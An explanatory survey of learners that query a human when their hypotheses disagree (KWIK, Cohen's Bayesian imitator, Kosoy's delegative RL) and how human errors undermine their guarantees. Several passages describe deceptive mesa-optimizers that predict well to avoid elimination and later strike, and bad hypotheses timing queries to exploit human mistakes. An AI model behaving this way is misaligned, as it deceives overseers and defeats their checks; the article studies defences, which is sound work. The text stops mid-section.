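# When the human can be wrong: learners that ask for help when their hypotheses disagree

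## How a learner that asks on disagreement works, and what it assumes about the answers

A machine-learning system infers a rule from examples and applies it to new cases. Several rules may fit the examples equally well but disagree about a case the examples did not cover. If a person is available, the system can pass that case to them instead of guessing, as when a doctor reads a scan or a driver takes the wheel. In active learning, where the algorithm picks the cases that a human labels, the usual aim of asking is to need fewer labels. In AI safety, researchers want learners to ask so that they can avoid harmful mistakes. A learner cannot rely on trial and error when a single mistake can do lasting harm, but by asking, it can find out what a person would do without first getting it wrong. Several such learners have mathematical guarantees, nearly all of which depend on what kind of answers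 the human gives.

A hypothesis is a rule that gives an output, or a probability for each possible output, for every case. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each one a hypothesis weight, the probability that it is the right one, either before the data (the prior) or after them (the posterior). Bayes' rule updates the weights by multiplying each one by the probability its hypothesis gave to the answer received, then rescaling them to sum to one. If one hypothesis gave that answer probability 0.9 and another gave it 0.3, the first one's weight triples relative to the second's. The plausible set contains the hypotheses that still have enough weight to count. The true hypothesis is the one that matches the target, which may be the correct answer or the human's own behaviour. A consensus learner acts alone only when all the hypotheses in the plausible set agree, and otherwise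 asks the human a question, called a query.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells an old parable that shows why asking on disagreement is useful. The US army trains a network to tell American tanks from Soviet ones, and it does suspiciously well. All the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network has learned to measure brightness. A learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would ask a human about the first bright picture of an American tank, because the two hypotheses would label it differently.

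### The consensus algorithm

The alignment researcher Abram Demski described a general form of the procedure in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) and called it the consensus algorithm, for want of a better name.

1. Assemble a finite ensemble of hypotheses. A Bayesian might take the hundred with the greatest weight, or all those above 0.01%. Someone who trains neural networks might run the training a hundred times from different starting points.
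2. For each new case, compare the outputs. If they agree, give that output. If they do not, give none and ask for further feedback.
3. When the feedback arrives, edit the list. Throw out the hypotheses that were wrong and, in the Bayesian version, bring in any whose weight now exceeds the cut-off.

Demski left open how closely the hypotheses must agree. One could require only that they all rank the same option first, or that their probabilities fall within a small range.

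Alignment researchers became interested in the algorithm because they feared that training, which searches a very large space of hypotheses for those that score well, might find goal-directed programs ("mesa-optimizers"). Such a program could predict well to stay under consideration, then produce a harmful output at a time it chose. Researchers could not identify it from its record, because until then it would predict as well as a harmless hypothesis. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Michael Cohen, 2021) proposed bounding what such a program could accomplish by having the learner ask for help whenever plausible models disagree.

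Suppose that one member of the ensemble is harmless and always right, or at least never less accurate than the others. The learner outputs nothing without that member's agreement. If a bad hypothesis makes the same prediction as the good one, it does no harm, and if it makes a different one, the human decides. Cohen pointed out in the discussion of his post that a single query is enough to interrupt a bad hypothesis, even if it has many times the weight of the true one. Under a majority vote or a weighted average, the heavier hypothesis would win.

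A bad hypothesis can still block the learner from acting on its own by disagreeing. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related algorithm for generative models that has the same problem. The algorithm draws a candidate output from one of several models and tends to release it only if other models would have produced it with similar probability. After a set number of failed rounds, it abstains. The safety bound holds even if only one of the models is safe, but in that case an adversary can force the algorithm to abstain. In a consensus learner, a person has to deal with every abstention, and Demski thought that bad hypotheses' control over when the system asks was the likely deal-breaker.

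Running a hundred hypotheses also takes about a hundred times as much computation as running one. Demski estimated that an ensemble of around ten systems might be enough if a training method yields a safe system one time in ten, but that around ten thousand would be needed if the rate is one in ten thousand. Even these figures assume that the training runs succeed or fail independently, which he doubted.

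### KWIK learning and the price of elimination

KWIK, from "knows what it knows", is a set of rules that a learner must satisfy. The consensus algorithm is one way of satisfying them, though some people call the algorithm itself KWIK learning. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK as a game. The environment picks a target function from a known class of hypotheses, then presents inputs one at a time, in any order, even one that makes learning hard. For each input, the learner either makes a prediction or outputs "I don't know", and it observes the label only if it outputs "I don't know". A run fails if any prediction is more than ε from the truth, and the probability of a failed run may not exceed δ. The number of "I don't know" outputs must stay under a bound that depends on ε, δ and the class.

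Unlike older frameworks, which count the learner's mistakes, KWIK allows no mistakes and counts the questions the learner asks. KWIK also makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, which matters when the learner's own actions affect which inputs it sees next.

In the simplest case, there are N deterministic hypotheses, one of them is true, and every answer is correct. The enumeration algorithm of Li and colleagues keeps a list of the hypotheses that no answer has yet contradicted. If they all give the same output for the next input, the learner gives that output, which must be right because the true hypothesis is on the list. The learner therefore never makes an unassisted error, meaning a wrong output given without asking. If the hypotheses disagree, the learner queries, receives the correct answer and deletes every hypothesis that predicted something else. Each query removes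 at least one hypothesis, because two different outputs cannot both be correct, but never the true one. The list starts with N hypotheses and always keeps at least one, so the learner makes at most N−1 queries.

In their example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is in, unless a certain peacemaker is in too, but the owner doesn't know who either of them is. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 89 queries. An owner who memorized the outcome for each group of patrons might need 1,024.

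A smaller running example has ten hypotheses, h₁ to h₁₀, with equal prior weight. Each answers yes or no to any case, and h₁ is the true one. The bound is nine queries. If each disputed case splits the surviving hypotheses about evenly, four queries are enough, reducing the ten hypotheses to five, three, two and then one. The learner needs all nine if each false hypothesis is the only one to disagree with the others on a different case, because each query then eliminates just one hypothesis.

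A learner cannot safely avoid most of the nine queries by ignoring a lone dissenting hypothesis. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave the reason in a comment on Cohen's post. In his example, exactly one hypothesis dissents on each of a series of decisions. The dissenter is a false hypothesis raising a false alarm on every decision but one, where it is the true hypothesis and all the false ones agree on the same catastrophic action. The learner cannot tell which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. With equal priors, the number of queries then grows as one over the prior weight of the true hypothesis, whereas for a learner allowed some mistakes it could grow as only the logarithm of that quantity. Cohen accepted the example but thought it far from typical, because early observations tend to refute a large share of the hypotheses at once. That may well hold for honest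 errors, but it is harder to rely on if the errors are deliberately timed.

A learner that refuses to guess can need many queries even without an adversary. Suppose it must learn which of n yes/no attributes must all be present for a positive label. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most n+1 mistakes. Li and colleagues note that a KWIK learner, which asks instead of guessing, may need a number of queries that grows like 2 to the power n/2.

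### The Bayesian imitator

Elimination stops working when the human's behaviour is partly random. If a travel agent sends a client to a vegetarian restaurant two nights out of three, no single recommendation refutes the hypothesis that the agent does so one night out of three. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) extends the consensus idea to this setting. Its learner imitates a human demonstrator, whose policy (her way of choosing actions) may be random and may depend on everything that has happened so far. There are no resets and no separate training phase. At each step the imitator does four things.

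1. It updates the weights, using only the steps at which it queried. The weight of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to each action that the demonstrator chose. Actions that the imitator chose by itself are no evidence about her, so the product skips them.
2. It forms the plausible set with a threshold, α. Rank the hypotheses by weight, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ and so on. The nth stays if wₙ ≥ α(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).
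3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the plausible set assigns to it.
4. These minimum probabilities usually sum to less than one. With the leftover probability the imitator queries, and the demonstrator picks the action for that step.

To illustrate the second step with invented numbers, suppose five hypotheses have weights 0.50, 0.30, 0.14, 0.04 and 0.02. With α at 0.05, the learner keeps the third, since 0.14 is more than 0.05 × 0.94. It drops the fourth, since 0.04 is less than 0.05 × 0.98, and the fifth along with it. With α at 0.01, it keeps all five. A smaller α keeps more hypotheses and makes the learner more cautious, but the set can never hold more than 1/α of them. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Nobody knows that weight, so the designer has to estimate it, and Cohen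 and colleagues offer no general method for doing so.

For the last two steps, suppose that three hypotheses remain and that they give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The minimum is 0.6 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", so the imitator answers yes with probability 0.6, answers no with probability 0.1, and queries with the remaining 0.3. Deterministic hypotheses are the limiting case. If they agree, one action has a minimum of 1 and the imitator never queries. If they disagree, every minimum is 0 and it always queries. This is the rule used in the running example.

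Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. For each restaurant she randomly chooses four features, such as a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes, with probabilities that suit the client. A client quits if there is strong enough statistical evidence that the choices come from the wrong probabilities. There are 3¹² hypotheses, about half a million, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator queried the agent about 487 times on average, and no client quit. Only three steps in eight call for a recommendation, so the agent herself handled roughly 4% of the recommendations. At step 1,000 of one run, the plausible hypotheses gave a certain combination of features for the second client probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, and the imitator cautiously used the lowest, so it would choose that combination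 unaided with probability 0.11.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any countable class of demonstrators, the query probability tends to zero and the true hypothesis very probably stays plausible if α is small enough. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies a version of the threshold rule to theories of the environment. If every theory that passes the threshold gives an action a probability of harm below some limit, the true probability is very unlikely to exceed that limit.

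### The true hypothesis has to be on the list

All these arguments assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that hypotheses have to fit inside the learner, and the world is too big to fit.

Cohen thought that imitation escapes this, because an imitator can be bigger than the person it models. Demski was not persuaded, because even a person with only a hundred neurons, each with ten settings, would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible configurations, and the ensemble would have to include the exact one. A near-copy is not enough for the consensus argument, since it will sometimes be less accurate than a luckier rival and may drop out as a result. The remaining bad hypotheses could then agree on a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues come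 close to conceding the point in the 2022 paper, where they write that the assumption is infeasible in many contexts and leave approximate versions of it to later work.

The condition requires the true hypothesis to be on the list at the start and to stay there. The second requirement is easy for a designer to overlook. Taylor and colleagues include it when they make KWIK's good behaviour conditional on at least one good hypothesis remaining plausible. Even if the designer chose the initial hypotheses well, bad answers can lead the learner to discard the true one.

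### Three assumptions about the human

**The learner assumes the answers are correct.** Li and colleagues state that the enumeration algorithm applies when observations are noise free. The proof needs this because the algorithm deletes every hypothesis that disagrees with the human's answer, so the true hypothesis survives only if its output matches that answer. KWIK learning can handle noise in some simple classes, but it needs more observations. To learn a coin's bias to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, their bound requires 185 tosses, whereas one noise-free observation of the bias would be enough. They list as an open problem whether there is a general way to make a deterministic KWIK algorithm tolerate noise.

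The imitator's assumption about the answers is less visible, because the imitator aims to copy the demonstrator's own behaviour, and even a foolish action is hers. The assumption enters through the weight update. The proof that queries become rare treats each recorded answer as a draw from a policy with positive prior weight. If she means one thing and clicks another, the recorded answers come from a different policy, one that includes her slips. The imitator learns the slips too if that policy is among its hypotheses; otherwise, the proof no longer applies.

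**The answers are prompt.** In the enumeration algorithm, the label arrives and the list shrinks before the next input appears. The count of N−1 depends on this. If answers take a day and twenty cases of one disputed kind come in meanwhile, the learner in the running example sends twenty queries about a disagreement that the first answer would have settled. When the imitator queries, the demonstrator must also answer at once, because the demonstrator's choice is the action for that same step. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops Bayesian weights and lets the learner generalize from similar past cases, but it still assumes a mentor who has a fixed policy and answers within the time step.

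**The query does not influence the answer.** In KWIK learning, the environment fixes the target before the first input, and the answer is a function of the input alone, so it cannot depend on whether or how often the learner has asked before. Cohen and colleagues' strongest results compare the whole course of events under the imitator with what would have happened had the demonstrator acted throughout. These results require a condition they call fairness. A demonstrator is fair if their behaviour does not depend on the record of which past actions were queried, so an expert whose skill has declined after months without a question is not fair. The environment must be fair as well.

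The proof needs this condition where it multiplies probabilities across steps. As long as the true hypothesis is plausible, the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's own. Queries add θ times her probability, where θ is the query probability, so the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times hers. In the example with "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, if the first hypothesis is true, the demonstrator says "no" with probability 0.1. Under the imitator, "no" has probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, which is 1.3 times as much. Multiplying such factors over many steps limits how much likelier any sequence of events can become, provided that after the same events she would act the same way whether she is acting throughout or only answering queries. If being asked changes her, the proof compares the imitator with a demonstrator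 who behaves differently from the one it queries.

Of the three assumptions, correctness is the quickest to fail. Suppose that on the first case of the running example, h₁ and six other hypotheses give yes, three give no, and the human mistakenly answers no. The learner deletes the seven hypotheses that gave yes, including the true one, and no later answer can restore it.

The wrong answer also triggers no warning. The enumeration algorithm treats an empty list as proof that the target was never on it, but with yes/no answers the list cannot become empty, because the learner queries only when at least one remaining hypothesis predicts each answer. The three hypotheses that remain here can lead to at most two more queries. Every answer, right or wrong, removes at least one hypothesis, so the total stays within the promised nine. After the last query, the learner acts alone on a false rule.

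## Deciding whether the answers define the target or only report on it

In the running example, the learner deleted h₁, which predicted yes, because the human said "no". Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted the learner to do. If it was meant to find the right answers, the human's "no" was a false report about them. If it was meant to do whatever this person would do, the "no" was a correct observation, so h₁ was never the true hypothesis and the learner was right to delete it.

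Before picking an update rule, the designer has to decide whether the human's answers define the target or only report on it, because this can't be determined from the data. If a radiologist overlooks one small tumour in twenty, a learner meant to copy her readings succeeds when it also overlooks one in twenty. If the learner is meant to find tumours, it has to do better than she does, even though her readings may be all it has to learn from.

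### Copying someone who makes mistakes

The Bayesian imitator of Cohen and colleagues can tolerate errors that would make the enumeration algorithm fail, because an answer eliminates one of its hypotheses only if that hypothesis gave the answer zero probability. Suppose one kind of case keeps coming up, the right answer to it is yes, and the demonstrator says yes nine times out of ten. Three hypotheses give "yes" probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.7. After nine yeses and one no, the no has eliminated the hypothesis that she never errs. The 0.9 hypothesis gave those ten answers about 3.2 times the probability that the 0.7 hypothesis did, so its relative weight has grown by that factor. With more answers, the learner settles on an accurate description of how she answers, including her mistakes.

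Cohen and colleagues show that the true hypothesis stays plausible throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight and α the threshold. The reciprocal of the true hypothesis's current weight starts at 1/w. Individual answers can raise or lower it, but it does not rise on average when answers are weighted by how often she gives them. A positive quantity that starts at 1/w and never rises on average has a chance of at most α/w of ever reaching 1/α. If it never does, the weight stays above α and the hypothesis stays in the plausible set. This argument does not depend on whether her answers are correct. With ten equally weighted hypotheses, an α of 0.01 keeps the true one with probability at least 90%, and an α of 0.001 with at least 99%.

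If the hypotheses described right answers instead of the person's behaviour, the averaging step would fail, because an error-prone person gives answers in different proportions from those the true hypothesis predicts. The reciprocal can then grow without limit.

The drawback of this tolerance is that the imitator also makes her mistakes. In the example, once the 0.7 hypothesis drops out, the imitator stops asking and answers "no" one time in ten. If she always misreads a certain kind of scan, the plausible hypotheses all eventually predict the misreading, and the imitator repeats it without asking.

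A record of the human's answers does not show which variation is deliberate and which is error, so having the learner always give her most frequent answer is not a reliable way to filter out slips. This rule works in the yes/no case only because her most frequent answer happens to be right, which the learner cannot establish from her answers alone. It would also fail the clients of the travel agent in Cohen and colleagues' toy problem, who want a vegetarian restaurant on some nights and not on others.

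### Rare mistakes and common ones

While the true hypothesis is plausible, the imitator is at most 1 + θ times as likely as the demonstrator to take any given action, where θ is the query probability. If the demonstrator makes a mistake 5% of the time, the imitator therefore makes it with probability at most 10%, and this bound falls towards 5% as θ approaches zero. The guarantee gives no bound below 5%. Over a hundred such cases, the demonstrator and a good imitator are each 99% likely to make the mistake at least once.

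The strongest theorem of Cohen and colleagues, Preserving Unlikeliness, concerns events that the demonstrator would almost never bring about. If she and the environment are both fair, the theorem bounds the probability of any bad event in the first t steps under the imitator by a function of the event's probability had she acted throughout. The bound goes to zero as that probability does. It covers only runs in which the true hypothesis stays plausible, so the event's total probability can exceed the bound by up to α/w.

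The bound shrinks very slowly, roughly as one over the cube of a logarithm. Each step can multiply the probability of a course of events by 1 + θ, and Cohen and colleagues can limit θ only on average. In a sufficiently rare event, the imitator might keep querying for far longer than usual, so that these factors compound.

By their formulas, the theorem's bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than e to the power −(t²s)^(1/3). Here t is the number of steps, s is |A|(24/w + 12)/α³, and |A| is the number of possible actions. For ten equally weighted hypotheses, two possible answers, an α of 0.01 and a hundred steps, that threshold is about 10⁻⁷⁴⁴⁶. No real safety requirement involves such a small number. The analysis is probably very loose, since s also bounds the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities. In the travel-agent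 problem, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, whereas the imitator made about 487 queries. A designer can conclude from the theorem that rare events stay rare in the limit, but can't use it to get a practical figure for a particular system.

Cohen and colleagues wanted a result of this form because people tolerate a one-in-ten chance of many bad things but keep the chance of devastating events well below one in a hundred. A rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% should worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%, and a bound on average loss does not capture this difference.

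In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue informally that because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, an imitator that did so would be a very poor imitation and easy to tell from a person. They devote most of the paper to rebutting arguments that a subroutine inside an advanced imitator could hijack it. Even if the rebuttals succeed, the reasoning covers only things people don't do, so it doesn't extend to misdiagnoses or careless code, which people produce every day.

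It also does not extend to a reward-seeking agent that designers merely keep close to an imitator. Developers commonly train language models for reward while penalizing departures from a purely predictive base model. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the base model is a Bayesian model of a trusted person, this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent.

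### When a poor answer costs nothing extra

Demski worried that a bad hypothesis could force the consensus algorithm to query the human just when the human would answer badly. In the discussion under *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Cohen replied that for an imitator the timing makes no difference. If the human would act poorly when called on, then every reasonable hypothesis predicts the poor action. Suppose 99 out of 100 hypotheses predict it. If the last one agrees, the imitator takes the poor action by itself, and if it disagrees, the imitator calls on the human, who takes the same action. The bad hypothesis's disagreement therefore doesn't change the action, and the hypothesis loses weight for its wrong prediction.

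The reply is sound for the case it describes, but it depends on which human the learner is copying. Demski imagined a driver who normally drives well but crashes because the call comes mid-sip. The recorded answers then come from a startled driver, so good hypotheses predict what a startled driver does, and the imitator will drive that way even when it does not ask. Asking at a bad moment adds no damage beyond what is already in the learned policy. Cohen accepted this and called the learned behavior "much worse" than a badly timed query.

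Cohen's remedy is to warn the demonstrator a few steps before a likely query. The demonstrator starts driving in a simulator that shows the same road, and the imitator records only what they do once the car defers to them. A small team could cover many cars, though false alarms would increase the number of calls. The target becomes a driver who has had about five seconds to take in the situation, and he thought such a driver would not crash significantly more often than an ordinary one. The imitation theorem does not depend on this empirical claim about people, but the designer does, because the theorem guarantees only that the imitator will resemble whoever gives the answers.

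The reply also requires the good hypotheses to have predicted the mistake. If they all describe careful drivers, a slip counts against them. If the best hypothesis gave a slip a probability of 0.1% and a bad one gave it 10%, that slip multiplies the bad hypothesis's weight by 100 relative to the best one's. Realizability rules this out in the long run only if the list includes a hypothesis that matches how often and where this person errs.

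When the target is a fact, the reply fails altogether. The true hypothesis about a tumour predicts "tumour" even when the radiologist misses it. Her wrong answer then does harm in the present case and counts as evidence against the true hypothesis in all later ones. A bad hypothesis that can choose when to ask benefits from waiting until she is tired. Demski's other objection, that a query is itself a way of affecting the world, would hold even if every answer were correct.

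### Doing as well as a mentor

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) judge a learner by the reward it collects, not by how closely its actions resemble those of its human mentor. The learner's regret is the expected total reward of the mentor acting alone for T steps minus that of the learner over T steps from the same starting state. The environment never resets, some errors are irreversible, and there may be infinitely many states, so the learner may never see the same state twice.

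At each step the algorithm works as follows.

1. A default learner, which keeps weights on the policies in a known class, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks among earlier unfamiliar states in which the mentor chose that same action. If the nearest one is too far from the present state, it asks the mentor and does what she does.
3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random, with a fixed probability, to update the weights.

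The agent therefore asks at random or because a state is unfamiliar, not because its hypotheses disagree. Comparing a new state with earlier ones works only if the action the mentor chose in a similar earlier state would have nearly the same consequences in the new state as the action she would choose there. The agent must also be able to measure the distance between states exactly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still an open problem.

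Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of queries are both sublinear in T, the number of steps, so both become negligible per step as T grows. For states with n dimensions, both are of order T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 for one dimension and about 530,000, more than half of all steps, for ten. On long runs, random queries make up most of the query bound, because the part for unfamiliar states grows as a smaller power of T. They acknowledge that the bounds are only barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could improve them significantly.

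The proof first bounds how much more irreparable damage the agent does than the mentor over the whole run, and this excess shrinks to zero as T grows. It then splits the regret into two parts. The first comes from reaching worse states than the mentor would have, and is at most T times the excess damage. The second comes from choosing worse actions in the states the agent does reach, and stays small because the agent learns to predict the mentor's choices.

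The theorem requires the mentor's policy to belong to the known class, be fixed and depend only on the present state, but it does not require the policy to be good. Plaut and colleagues illustrate irreversibility with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). The agent's regret is T − 1 if it goes to Hell when the mentor goes to Heaven, but zero if it follows her to Hell.

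The agent also never observes rewards. Plaut and colleagues point out that its behaviour therefore depends only on the environment and the mentor, and that a single run satisfies their catastrophe bounds for every admissible reward function at once. This strengthens the result, but it also means the agent would behave the same way whether the true rewards made the mentor's choices excellent or terrible, so it cannot notice when she is wrong.

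This theorem does not cover random slips, because a mentor who sometimes gives different answers in the same state does not have a policy of the required form. It does cover a mentor with fixed bad habits, while Cohen and colleagues' result covers both kinds of error. Both guarantees use the human's own performance as the standard, so neither shows that the learner's actions are right.

### Two worlds with the same answers

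No update rule, however clever, can in general extract the right answers from a fallible human's record. An example with two hypotheses, A and B, shows why. The human gives the answers in the last column.

| Case | A predicts | B predicts | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |

In one world, A is true and the human is wrong wherever A and B differ. In the other, B is true and the human is always right. She gives the same answers in both worlds, no matter how many cases the learner asks about.

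An update rule works from the cases and the answers, which are the same in both worlds, so the resulting weights and the learner's behaviour are also the same. In Bayesian terms, each combination of a true hypothesis and a pattern of errors gave the answers a probability of 1, so the answers don't change the relative weights set by the prior. If the designer began with odds of 19 to 1 that the human is right, the odds are still 19 to 1 after a million answers.

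If the learner acts alone on case 2, it is wrong in one of the two worlds. Randomizing does not help, because its error probabilities in the two worlds still add up to one. If it asks and does what the human says, it is wrong whenever A is true. A consensus learner that assumes answers are correct deletes A after case 2 and acts on B from then on, with the same confidence in either world.

An imitator doesn't need to distinguish the two worlds, because the human behaves the same way in both. Cohen and colleagues therefore don't need to assume anything about her accuracy. Answers can reveal only how a person answers. To learn more than that, the learner needs something else, such as a limit on how often people err on such questions or its own observations of what happens after it acts.

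Vanessa Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar pair of environments to show why a learner needs a human. In one, action a earns a reward of 1 each time, and action b leads to a trap with no further reward. In the other, the two actions are swapped. No learner can do well in both without help, because trying the wrong action once ends all future reward. A reliable advisor could show which action is safe with one demonstration. If the advisor may be wrong about which action is the trap, the learner still can't know which one is safe.

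### Doing better than the advisor

Kosoy's solution relies on information that does not come from the advisor's answers, namely the reward. In each round of delegative reinforcement learning, the agent either acts or delegates the action to an advisor. If it delegates, it sees what the advisor did and which state followed. Kosoy proves that the agent can approach the best possible long-run reward even if the advisor is far from the best, on these assumptions:

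- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the next state depends only on the present state and action.
- One of N hypotheses is true. Each specifies both how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor chooses them.
- All the hypotheses share the same reward function, which gives the reward for each state.
- Under every hypothesis the advisor is "ε-sane" for the environment that the hypothesis describes. In every state, the advisor takes only actions that lose no long-run value, and takes some long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε.

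An action loses long-run value if it lowers the best average reward the agent could still achieve over a very long future. Entering a trap does this, but wasting a few rounds does not. An advisor can therefore waste time, choose at random among safe actions and pick the best one only once in a hundred tries, and still be sane for an ε just under 0.01.

The agent works in intervals and drops any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and plans the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action must be safe, because one of the hypotheses is true and a sane advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent delegates. The agent is therefore a consensus learner whose hypotheses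 have to agree on which actions are safe but not on which are best.

Kosoy states the bounds in terms of a discount factor γ, the weight of the next round's reward relative to the present one. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of rounds that matter. The bound on total regret, now measured against the best policy instead of the advisor, grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the bound on delegations grows as the horizon to the power 1/4. For a horizon of a million, these powers are about 32,000 and 32. They are multiplied by constants that can be large, because both constants grow faster than N to the power 1.5. The constants also depend on ε. If the advisor finds the best action 16 times less often, the regret bound roughly doubles and the delegation bound rises about eightfold, as long as 1/ε is much larger than the number of actions.

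Kosoy's example of a poor but sane advisor is one who chooses at random among slot machines, none of which can do lasting harm. An agent that always delegated would do no better than chance. An agent can instead find the best machine by combining the advisor's guarantee of safety with what it knows about rewards. Under Plaut and colleagues' definition, an agent that only matched this advisor would have zero regret.

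The post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) first presented the result, with a slightly weaker condition on the advisor. The action that the advisor takes with probability above ε only has to be nearly optimal, meaning that the loss from choosing it vanishes faster than 1 − γ as γ approaches 1. The reward is again the same under every hypothesis, and the agent observes it directly.

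In an earlier post of Kosoy's, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent lacks this information. Only the advisor knows the reward, so the agent has to infer from the advisor's choices what is worth doing as well as what is safe. Occasional good choices are not enough for this, so Kosoy had to assume that the advisor is more likely to take the optimal action than any other. This rules out the one of the two worlds in which the human usually errs, and a designer would need some reason to believe the assumption holds.

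Even requiring the advisor only to be sane is demanding. The 2017 post extends the result to environments with "corrupt" states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable. The advisor must never take an action that could lead from an uncorrupted state to a corrupted one. Kosoy called this requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe. If a catastrophe can happen while the advisor hesitates, hesitating loses long-run value and the advisor is no longer sane. MIRI's summary of the work, *New paper* (2019), also describes the models' simplifying assumptions as unrealistic, and mentions a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not.

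Under this assumption, the advisor can be arbitrarily mediocre but must never take an unsafe action. Suppose an action leads to a trap one time in a hundred, and the advisor takes it once by mistake without falling into the trap. The true hypothesis assigned zero probability to the advisor taking that action, so its weight falls to zero. Every surviving hypothesis assigned the action some probability, which means the action is safe under that hypothesis. The agent may then take it repeatedly without asking.

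## Estimating how often people answer such questions wrongly

A learner meant to find the right answers, not just copy a person, needs some information about how often that person is wrong. A designer is most likely to have an average over ordinary cases, such as a radiologist's error rate on a year's scans. But a consensus learner asks only when its plausible hypotheses disagree, so it needs the person's error rate on those cases.

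A person's error rate on the questions a learner asks can differ greatly from their overall error rate. Suppose a radiologist misreads 2% of all scans and the learner queries her about 5% of them. She might misread 20% of the queried scans and about 1% of the others. If she read all the others correctly, she could misread 40% of the queried scans and still have an overall error rate of 2%.

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, call most active learning strategies "noise seeking" on many natural problems, because the most informative cases are typically also the most error-prone. Their example is the search for a cut-off on a scale, where every case above the cut-off is a yes. A learner that always asks about the midpoint of the range still in doubt can find the cut-off among a thousand positions with ten questions. The questions get closer and closer to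 the cut-off, where people find it hardest to tell yes from no. One wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and the learner never returns to the half that contains the cut-off.

Some cases on which hypotheses disagree are easy for a person to label, such as the American tank in sunshine in the tank parable, where the hypotheses about tank type and brightness disagree. Hypotheses may disagree because a case is difficult, or only because the learner has seen nothing like it. The designer therefore has to measure how often people answer the learner's questions wrongly, rather than infer it from their average error rate over all cases. The error rate on those questions will be even higher if a bad hypothesis can disagree selectively when the human is likely to make a mistake.

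### Six models of human error

Every guarantee for a learner that asks a fallible human assumes some pattern of errors, called noise. In the definitions below, each question has two possible answers, and η(x) is the probability that the human answers case x wrongly.

An error budget limits the total number of wrong answers to k but doesn't restrict when they occur. A clerk who looks up every answer in a file and makes at most two mistakes in a whole project fits this model with k = 2. Finding k + 1 errors refutes the model. Ulam's problem, a well-known puzzle, is to determine how many questions it takes to identify one element of a set if a limited number of the answers may be false. A budget makes sense only for a limited number of questions, since anyone who errs at a steady rate will eventually exceed it.

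Under random classification noise, every answer is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the others. For example, someone who knows all the answers might hit the wrong one of two keys once in fifty times. η has to be below one half, because at one half the answers would be no better than coin tosses. The model is wrong if errors are more common for some kinds of case than others, come in runs, or recur when the same person gets the same question again.

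Massart noise lets the error rate vary from case to case, as long as it never exceeds a cap below one half. A radiologist who misreads 1% of clear scans and 30% of faint ones fits this model with a cap of 30%. The model fails if most answers are wrong on even one kind of case, however rare. In Wu, Grama and Szpankowski's *Robust Online Classification* (2024), an opponent may choose a new rate for each case, anywhere between zero and the cap. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) makes the error probability depend on both the labeller's accuracy and the uncertainty of the case. One of Wu and colleagues' bounds on mistakes, for a learner that sees a noisy answer after every case, grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the cap. Raising the cap from 10% to 45% multiplies this bound by 64.

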